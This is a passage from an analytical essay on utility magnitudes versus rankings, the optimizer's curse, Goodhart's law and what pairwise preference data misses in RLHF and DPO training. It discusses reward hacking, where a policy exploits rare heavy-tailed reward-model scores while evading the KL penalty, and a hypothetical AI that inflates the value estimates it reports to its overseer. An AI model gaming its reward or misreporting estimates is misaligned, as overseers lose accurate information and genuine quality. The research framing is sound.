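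That states the magnitude view plainly, but it is an intuition. Someone who doesn't share it can still accept the long-run argument as a reason to take the option with the higher expected value, which is all the ranking view recommends. A gambler choosing one plan for all 100 plays compares 450 with 400 and needs to know only which is larger, though the size is useful for predicting the total.

### Adding up different people's utilities

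Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't by itself justify adding utilities across people, since each person's unit and zero are arbitrary. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seemed to justify it. Suppose that every person's preferences over gambles meet the axioms, that society's preferences meet them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi saw this as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total of everyone's wellbeing. If he was right, society should weigh the sizes of people's utility gains against one another.

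Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities may not measure wellbeing. Suppose two people's wellbeing is proportional to their money, but they dislike risk, so they choose the gamble with the highest expected square root of the money. Society can give them $4,000 each, or $9,000 to one and nothing to the other. If $9,000 has a utility of 1 for each of them, $4,000 has a utility of 2/3. With equal weights, the even split scores 4/3 and the uneven one scores 1. But the uneven split produces more wellbeing, 9 units against 8, counting one unit per $1,000. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't have to be a sum of wellbeing.

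In 1991 John Weymark restated the objection in the language of measurement theory and sided with Sen. Adding people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities gives a convenient formula for society's ranking, but another formula, using different numbers for each person, could express the same ranking.

Harsanyi's defenders can deny that Sen's case is possible. John Broome has argued that we have no clear idea of how amounts of good compare apart from how we weigh them against each other, including under risk. On that view, the two people in the example do get less good from the last $5,000 than from the first $4,000. To reject this, Sen's side must hold that amounts of wellbeing exist independently of anyone's choices between gambles. So someone can make Sen's objection while believing that these magnitudes are real, and deny only that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures them.

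I think Sen and Weymark are right about what the theorem proves. The theorem also leaves the weights open. If we double one person's utilities and halve their weight, society's ranking stays the same, so someone still has to judge whether one person's gain is as large as another's. If different options lead to different numbers of people, the zero point of the utility scale also matters, because it determines whether adding a person raises or lowers the total.

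### After the choice

The most practical argument for the magnitude view is that people still use an expected value after they have picked an option. Suppose two research teams each rank their own projects, and a foundation can fund only one project. The first team's top two projects have expected values of 6.5 and 4.5, and the second team's have expected values of 20 and 19. Each team can choose its best project from its ranking alone, but the foundation needs to compare the sizes of the values to choose between the teams. This is true even if it heeds the warning of Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, against taking such estimates literally.

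Supporters of the ranking view reply, correctly, that the foundation faces another choice with its own list of options to rank, but these lists grow quickly. If ten teams each carry out one of their three projects, there are 59,049 possible combinations. If the value of a combination is the sum of its projects' values, the 30 project values are enough to rank all the combinations.

The view that only the ranking matters is harder to defend when an AI reports its estimates to an overseer. The AI that multiplies every estimate by ten and adds 100 still picks the right option, but it reports the option's value as 165 instead of 6.5. The overseer learns that the option would cost 50, approves it, and ends up with a net loss of 43.5.

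A supporter of the ranking view can say that the overseer was choosing between going ahead and doing nothing, and that nobody asked the AI to rank those two options. If the AI had ranked them with the cost included, it would have rated going ahead at −335 and doing nothing at 100, which is the right order. The loss came from comparing an inflated benefit with an uninflated cost.

This reply works for an agent that makes all the later choices itself and distorts every value in the same way. It works less well when the number goes to someone else, who compares it with costs and alternatives the agent never considered. An overseer without the number could ask the comparison-only agent whether the project is worth doing at a cost of 50, then 20, then 5, and keep narrowing the range until they found that the answer changes at 6.5. The overseer would then have learned the size of the benefit from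 comparisons alone. A ranking can replace the number only if it covers enough options for the overseer to work out the number from it.

Promises raise the same problem over time. The LessWrong commenter would not have minded if an AI predicted an extravagant utopia and delivered an ordinary one, but people who gave up their savings because of the prediction probably would. The ranking view can count giving up the savings as a bad choice caused by a bad comparison. If nobody acted on the prediction, the view implies that its size did no harm. One could still object that the AI misled people, but that objection is about honesty and would apply equally to a false weather report.

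## When errors in the estimates change which option is chosen

An AI that inflates all its estimates in the same way still picks the right option, even if it misleads the people who read its reports. Ordinary errors raise some estimates and lower others, so the optimizer's curse can lead to a wrong choice as well as a result that falls short of its estimate.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options that are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. The chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. The average shortfall grows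 with the number of options, to 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

None of this makes the analyst's choice worse, since every option was worth 0. To see when errors do lead to a worse choice, we can give the options different, evenly spaced true values and keep the same errors. Smith and Winkler did this too, but a mistake in their simulation made most of the disappointment figures too low. Their 2007 correction raised the figure for a gap of 1 between neighbouring true values, for example, from 0.22 to 0.54. The table uses the corrected figures, and its last column is calculated from the same set-up.

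| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Average value lost by not picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and in that case errors in the estimates can't lead to a worse choice. So the size of the disappointment is a poor guide to how much harm the errors do, as the ranking view would suggest. The analyst does lose something in the other rows, but can't avoid that loss by being more sceptical. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, no rule is better than choosing the option with the highest estimate.

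### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate for its likely error before ranking the options. This needs a prior, a belief about how the true values are spread out before anyone estimates them. Suppose they have mean m and variance t (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), and the errors have mean 0 and variance s. If the errors are independent of the true values, the estimates have variance t + s, and only the t part comes from real differences between options. When an estimate lies some distance from m, we should therefore expect a fraction t/(t + s) of that distance to be real:

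corrected estimate = m + [t/(t + s)] × (estimate − m).

When both distributions are normal, this is exactly the average true value of options with that estimate. The correction is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls unreliable ones further. In the example of three worthless options, t is 0, so the corrected estimates all equal the true value, 0.

If t and s are both 1 and m is 0, the highest of three estimates averages 1.20, while the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average. Shrinkage halves the estimate, which removes the average disappointment but doesn't change the choice. When every option has the same m, t and s, the correction multiplies every estimate by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This is a positive affine transformation, so it can't change their order.

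The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Take m = 0 and t = 1 again:

| Estimate | Error variance | Fraction kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.0 |

An agent that ranks options by their raw estimates chooses the first option and gets 0.25 less, on average, than it could have. The noisier option should rank first only if its estimate is above 4. Different priors can also reverse the order, even when the errors are equally large, if one option comes from a group that usually does better.

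A supporter of the ranking view can correctly say that the agent had the wrong ranking. But the agent can only get the right one by knowing how large its errors are compared with the real differences between options, which is information about sizes. Strictly speaking, an expected value uses probabilities that take account of everything the agent knows, including how reliable its methods are, so the option's expected value was always 0.75, not the raw 3. An agent with the right prior that ranks options by expected value in this strict sense avoids the optimizer's curse.

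### What goes into a comparison

The comparison-only agent from the LessWrong exchange reports no estimates, so it has none to shrink. Whether it makes this mistake depends on how it compares actions. If it takes into account everything it knows, including how unreliable its evidence is, it will rank the 1.5 above the 3 without producing either number. If it compares raw impressions, it will favour the options it understands least.

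This bias can be large. Suppose many options have true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimates have an error variance of 3 for half of the options and 0.5 for the other half. Among the options with estimates above 3, the noisy ones are about nine times as common as the reliable ones, but their true value averages only 0.97, compared with 2.27 for the reliable ones. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarizes an extreme version from the organization theorist James March's 1991 model of competing firms. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, whatever its average.

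An ordinary AI that ranks by raw estimates makes the same mistakes as a comparison-only agent that ranks by raw impressions, so a buyer still has no reason to think one is more dangerous than the other. But the ordinary AI's mistakes are easier to fix, because a buyer who knows its estimates and their error variances can shrink the estimates and rank the options again. A ranking alone doesn't contain enough information to do this.

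### When a very high score is a bad sign

Often nobody knows which estimates are noisy. An option's score is then evidence of both the option's quality and the score's own reliability, so a higher score can indicate a worse option. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) examined this possibility for success in business and other careers.

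In Liu and Tsay's model, an agent's performance depends on merit and on the strength of a rich-get-richer process, in which early success brings more success. This strength varies more between agents than merit does. Where the process is strong, a little early luck can grow into an enormous lead that has almost nothing to do with merit. The very best results therefore come mostly from agents for whom the process is strong, and the agents just below the top have the highest expected merit and the best prospects.

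A simpler example with normal errors has the same pattern. Suppose true quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The error variance is 0.25 for nine in ten options and 16 for the rest, and we can't tell which options have the larger variance.

| Score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.43 |
| 2.5 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.35 |

A reliable option almost never scores 4, so an option with that score is probably one of the noisy ones, and its score is weak evidence of its quality. Average quality starts to rise again at higher scores, but so slowly that an option must score above about 27 to be as good, on average, as one that scores 2.5.

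Liu and Tsay's real-world data come from a separate analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place, on average, with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. Chart position measures popularity, not merit, and Liu is describing evidence for his own theory. But ordinary regression to the mean would only narrow the gap between the two groups, and here their order reversed.

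More searching or tougher selection may not always help. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that even when performance is just skill plus noise, the average skill of those who survive selection may rise at first and eventually fall.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

The best-known practical argument from unequal reliability concerns charity. Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* warns against multiplying a few rough guesses together and giving to whichever charity gets the highest result, because this ignores how good the evidence is. By that method, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to let the child drown if a wild guess suggested that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives.

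He thought restaurant reviews were the purest example. A new restaurant has three reviews that average 5 stars, and an older one has 200 that average 4.75. Ranking by average puts the new one first, but hardly anyone would agree with that ranking. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. If we treat the restaurants this way, the new one drops to 3.97 and the older one only to 4.70.

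This is another form of shrinkage. If reviews of one beer have variance d, an average of n reviews has an error variance of d/n, and the fraction t/(t + s) becomes n/(n + d/t). Adding ten imaginary reviews therefore amounts to assuming that the variance among reviews of one beer is ten times the variance between beers. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed it had once used a higher number, and that when the site lowered it, obscure beers with high ratings overtook the famous ones.

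He also applied the formula to extravagant claims. Suppose the value of an action has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates its value at X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected estimate is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for 10 and about 0.01 for 100, so the bigger claims should move us less. Karnofsky used this against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens an unimaginable amount of harm if refused. But the result depends on the error growing along with the claim. If the error has a fixed size, a larger claim always has a larger corrected value, so a large enough threat would still justify paying the mugger.

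A correction can change the order of the options only if there is some asymmetry between them, as the formula shows. A commenter who took the ranking view in an online discussion of charity estimates made this point and saw no problem to solve. But the point is no objection to Karnofsky, because his examples are all asymmetric: three reviews against 200, or a visible child against a guess about research.

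### Where the prior comes from

The complaint that nobody knows what numbers to put into the formula is harder to answer. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented the Bayesian solution as rather straightforward. A former GiveWell analyst who had worked on its main cost-effectiveness models disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. Working out a prior from data requires many past estimates and careful measurements of how those programmes turned out, and most charities have no such records. GiveWell's case for treating parasitic worms, for instance, relied on follow-ups to a single study. Karnofsky had suggested using intuition, which may account for more than a formula can. The analyst agreed that intuitions deserve weight but thought it misleading to call the result Bayesian, since being ignorant is not the same as having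 a probability distribution.

Data can partly fill the gap when there are many similar options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does the statistician's own paper from a year later. This method estimates the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. If a hundred estimates have a variance of 4 and we know that their errors have a variance of 3, the true values must have a variance of about 1. A foundation could do this for a hundred comparable health programmes, but not for a single bet on a new technology.

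I think the analyst is right that people can rarely justify a precise prior. But if we refuse to choose one and rank by raw estimates of unequal reliability, we are acting as if the real differences between options were so large that the errors hardly mattered. A rough idea of the prior is often enough. In the example with estimates of 3 and 1.5, the noisy option should rank first only if t is greater than 2, so someone who can't say whether t is 0.5 or 1.5 still knows to take the other option.

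### When the measure itself is wrong

Each estimate so far was an attempt to measure the right thing, and more evidence would bring it closer to the truth. Goodhart's curse concerns a proxy that differs from what people want no matter how precisely we measure it. For example, if reviewers reward large portions and we care about flavour, collecting more reviews won't remove that mismatch.

The proxy equals the real value plus an error, where the error is now a permanent feature of the option. If real values and errors are independent and normal, the shrinkage formula still holds, and options with higher proxy scores are better on average. The agent is therefore right to pick the option with the highest score, even though that option's real value will on average be lower than its score.

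This can fail when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error greater than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Incomes and city sizes have heavy tails, but human heights don't. Suppose half of all options are worth 10 and half are worth 0. In one case, the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. In the other, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average real value of the options that score above each threshold.

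| Proxy score above | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

An option worth 10 needs an error greater than 90 to score above 100, while a worthless one needs an error greater than 100. With normal errors, the smaller error is nearly 15,000 times as likely, so practically every option that passes is a good one. With heavy-tailed errors, it is only 1.37 times as likely, and at a threshold of 1,000 the ratio falls to 1.03. Options that score this high do so because of extreme errors, which are almost as likely for worthless options as for good ones.

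Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that the real value and the error are independent, and that the real value has a finite mean and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises, the average real value of the options above it approaches the average for all options. They also proved that the average above the threshold grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and real value has no upper limit.

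In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) took a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added a small heavy-tailed error to form a proxy. As selection by the proxy became stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options rose, then dropped sharply back to where it had started. During the drop, the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated among the top options, so options with higher scores tended to be worse.

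They also give a rough rule for how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and goal over all options is ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies to heavy-tailed errors. With normal errors, the correlation among the top options falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy gets better towards the top, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an extremely good option.

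### Why rescaling the proxy doesn't help

Shrinking the extreme scores, for example by taking their logarithms, doesn't change which options an agent picks if it picks those with the highest scores. The options that score above 1,000 are the same ones whose logarithms are above 6.9, so their average value is still 5.1. No other transformation that keeps the order of the scores can do better, because the ranking itself is wrong. A comparison-only agent that compared options by this proxy would make the same mistake.

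The agent could do better by preferring scores just above 11 to scores of 1,000. But it would then no longer be ranking options by the proxy, and it would have to know the size and distribution of the errors to work out the score above which it should stop preferring higher scores.

Rescaling can matter when a system averages scores instead of picking the highest. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score answers. They then adjust the language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each answer, to raise the average score. A penalty based on the KL divergence discourages the policy from moving far from the original model.

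Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty offers no guarantee when the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the new policy behaves like the original 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives an answer that scores above 10,000. This adds about 10 to the average score. If the high-scoring answers are rarer but score even higher, the gain can stay the same while the penalty falls towards zero. The average score can therefore be as high as we like with almost no penalty and no improvement in real value.

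The sizes of the scores contribute to the problem here, unlike in a simple choice of the highest score. Limiting scores to a fixed range can remove the incentive to pursue rare, extreme ones. Developers of systems that play Atari games do something similar when they limit each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that this has a drawback when the extremes are real. A stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to make an enormous profit rather than a large one.

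They tested two reward models, both small by current standards, for heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model as well. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 and incurred a large penalty. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

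### Errors that depend on the real value

In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that pushing a language model hard towards a high reward eventually makes its answers worse. This shouldn't happen if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of real value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent.

In one example, high scores stop indicating high real value only because the errors depend on real value. Real value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mediocre options, those worth between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average 0 at every level of real value. An option without error scores above 6 only if it is worth more than 6, which happens about once in a billion cases. A mediocre option scores above 6 if its error is larger than some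 value between 5 and 7, depending on its real value, and this is far more common. As the score threshold rises, nearly all the options above it are mediocre, and their average real value approaches 0. This is another case of unequal reliability, because the options closest to average have the least reliable scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which a proxy's errors average 0 and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heaviest where the goal is most negative. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then makes the average value of the goal fall without limit.

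Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c (a measure of how far they move together), and a is greater than b. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about

[(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)] × m.

When c = 0, this is the shrinkage fraction a/(a + b). The goal keeps rising with the proxy whatever the covariance, even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the top options falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. A vanishing correlation therefore isn't by itself a sign that the agent should stop.

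In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Stricter selection then drives the goal down to 0, its lowest possible value, rather than back to its average of 1. The goal also falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. A designer therefore has to know which options have large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

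El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a small simulation of how this could happen. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy for the user's satisfaction underestimates how strongly they drift. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. The best setting had a real score of 56,539, while the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a real score of 986. A designer who had checked only the correlation would have had little warning of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

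## What comparisons between answers leave out when AI systems are trained

People who train language models usually show a labeller two answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives the model) and ask which is better. They rarely ask for a score, so the data is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the answers without measuring how much better one is. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise its average score. An average depends on the size of each score, so developers have to turn the labellers' choices into numbers whose sizes are meaningful.

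### From choices to scores

Most developers do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each answer has a score r, and

Pr(a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, labellers pick each one half the time. If one answer leads by 1, they pick it 73% of the time; a lead of 2 raises this to 88%, and a lead of 4.6 to 99%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences in score matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. But unlike the unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the unit of these scores isn't arbitrary, because doubling all the scores would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. Developers are inferring the size of the difference between two answers from how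 often labellers disagree about which is better.

Measuring directly how much people disagree requires many choices between the same two options. The website Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of anonymous language models, has such data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models there, or over 26,000 for each model. In ordinary training data, each answer typically appears in a single comparison. A reward model makes up for this with a neural network that predicts an answer's score from its text, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar answers. Developers train the network to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a sufficiently smooth true score, this method can recover the probabilities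 of people's choices.

They also argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry formula, since a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. This is the ranking view applied to reward models. It works well for a system that writes several answers to one prompt and shows the user the best. But the order of answers to each prompt isn't enough to decide how to train a model when improving its answers to some prompts makes its answers to others worse.

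Developers can also skip the separate reward model. In the standard method, if λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy has a simple form, which *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) restates from a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score/λ).

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, their scores differ by 2, and λ is 1. The trained model will give the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. We can also calculate the difference in score from how much training changed the two probabilities, so every policy implies a set of score differences between answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts these implied differences into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. This saves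 a step but relies on the same assumption about what people's choices reveal.

### Trade-offs between prompts

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that comparisons of answers are the wrong kind of data for choosing a model. In their main example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves spelling and style on two others. A labeller who compares the answers prompt by prompt prefers B's answer twice and A's once. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A's total is 100 and B's is 0.4.

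They prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it has. The proof needs two prompts and two models. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on this but weigh the prompts differently:

| | Value of model 1's lead on the first prompt | Value of model 2's lead on the second prompt | Better model overall |
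|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 3 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

Both developers would label every pair of answers the same way. An algorithm given only labels of this kind, however many, must therefore select the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

The same problem arose in the umbrella example, where the ranking of the outcomes did not determine which action had the higher expected utility. Whitfill and Slocum's proofs use the similarity between a gamble, which assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out, and a language model, which assigns an answer to each prompt it might receive.

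The theorem matters only if a model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. If some available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. To check whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a DPO training run. The average result improved, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the labeller's choice) than at the start. This suggests that training improves results on some prompts by worsening them on others. It doesn't prove that the trade-offs were unavoidable, since a different training run might have improved every example.

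Bradley–Terry scores have sizes, so a defender of current methods could say that developers use comparisons as more than a ranking. Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people choose an answer can be a bad guide to how much the choice matters. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements get large scores of about the same size. Whitfill and Slocum's other complaint, that a single comparison per pair can't reveal a frequency, is less convincing, because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. But even perfect knowledge of the frequencies wouldn't show that the medical improvement matters more.

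In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) tried to bound how much value a wrong choice loses, which the two-prompt proof leaves open. They treat a language model as a set of skills it has already learned, and training as the choice of which skill to use on which prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same skill for many of them. The values below fit one of their examples, in which the model must use a single skill for three prompts.

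| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skill C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column gives two points for coming first on a prompt and one for coming second, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is equivalent to this rule in this example, so it picks skill A even though C has the highest total. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, every comparison would have the same result, but A would be the right choice.

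Zhao and colleagues think this hurts reasoning in particular. A model that checks its work and backtracks may look worse on easy problems than one that answers directly, but it fails less often on hard ones, much like skill C. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid the problem by scoring answers automatically and averaging the scores. Zhao and colleagues prove that when only comparisons are available, for any starting model and training method there is some goal on which the trained model falls badly short. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable value exceeds the trained model's value by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often real goals resemble it.

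### Asking what an improvement is worth

To remedy this, Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. One labeller valued replacing an error code with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34, while a somewhat more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13.

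A modified version of DPO requires the difference in score implied by the policy to match the stated dollar amount, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which answer won. In theory, the modified version finds the best model if it has enough data and people value each extra dollar equally.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. The version of DPO with amounts chose a model that the labeller considered at least as good as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%.

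Those last two percentages add up to more than 100 because a tie counts as a correct choice for both methods. They correspond to 44 and 16 correct choices out of 48, so 12 of the cases must have been ties. Without the ties, the version with amounts won clearly, by 32 to 4. But the two methods made the same choice in 353 of the 401 cases and were right in 318 of those, so comparisons alone were usually enough here. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several designs for this experiment and expanded one that had looked promising, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

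They also trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on their real data. The table shows how often each method favoured the answer people preferred, and the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
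| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The version with amounts did no better overall, but it did better on the comparisons that mattered more and clearly worse on style. We should expect this if it gives up small improvements to gain large ones. Still, the evidence is thin. Both methods were barely better than chance over all comparisons, and both lost more than 94% of the contests on Arena-Hard. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a tenth of the setting used for the table, the version with amounts scored 65% over all comparisons and ordinary DPO scored 50%, while at two and a half times that setting both scored 34%.

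In another experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers and supplied exact differences in score. The version of DPO that used these amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. This shows how useful accurate amounts could be, but not whether people can supply them. In a small check, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. They also didn't pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. Whitfill and Slocum also rescaled each labeller's amounts to have the same spread, which assumes that the labellers care equally strongly on the whole.

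Many developers already collect graded preferences, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual ways of adding these grades to the Bradley–Terry formula are improvised, and proposes a statistical model built for ordered categories. On new data, the model predicts the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. Grades would separate the medical correction from the spelling mistake, but they don't show how many spelling mistakes would outweigh one medical error.

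### When users want different things

Whitfill and Slocum assume that one set of preferences, the developer's, decides which model is best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population of users who disagree, and take the goal to be the highest average utility. They measure a training method by its distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves,

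in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had. This assumes that we can compare and average different people's utilities, which choices between gambles don't establish by themselves.

In this set-up, each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a user picks one answer over another, with β times the user's utilities as the scores. Users with a higher β more reliably choose the answer they value more. Someone comparing a perfect answer (utility 1) with a worthless one (utility 0) picks the worthless one with probability 1/(1 + e^β).

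Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

For β = 5, e^−β is about 0.0067, so the bound is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53. In the worst case, no method covered by the theorem achieves more than about 39% of the best average utility, even with unlimited users.

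The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose that 19.9% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. For β = 5, every answer, including the special one, wins exactly half of its comparisons. But the special answer's average utility is 0.199, about 2.48 times the others' average of 0.080. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's preference gets weaker. With only one comparison per user, the data are indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so no method can do better than guess which answer is special.

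The problem arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a user's probability of choosing the special answer only about four times as far from one half.

| β | Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | Lower bound on distortion | Largest share of the best average utility that a method can guarantee |
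|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable, because their mistakes carry some information about how much better one answer is than the other. Users who sometimes pick the worse answer do so more often when the difference is small, whereas choices made without mistakes reveal only which answer is better.

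If each user makes two or more comparisons, the theorem covers only methods that give an answer that loses to every other answer a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of answers. RLHF meets this condition in the simple case where there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. A more sophisticated method might identify the minority by looking at which choices come from the same user. If each user compared the same pairs many times, a developer could work out that user's utilities almost exactly.

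### How much RLHF loses

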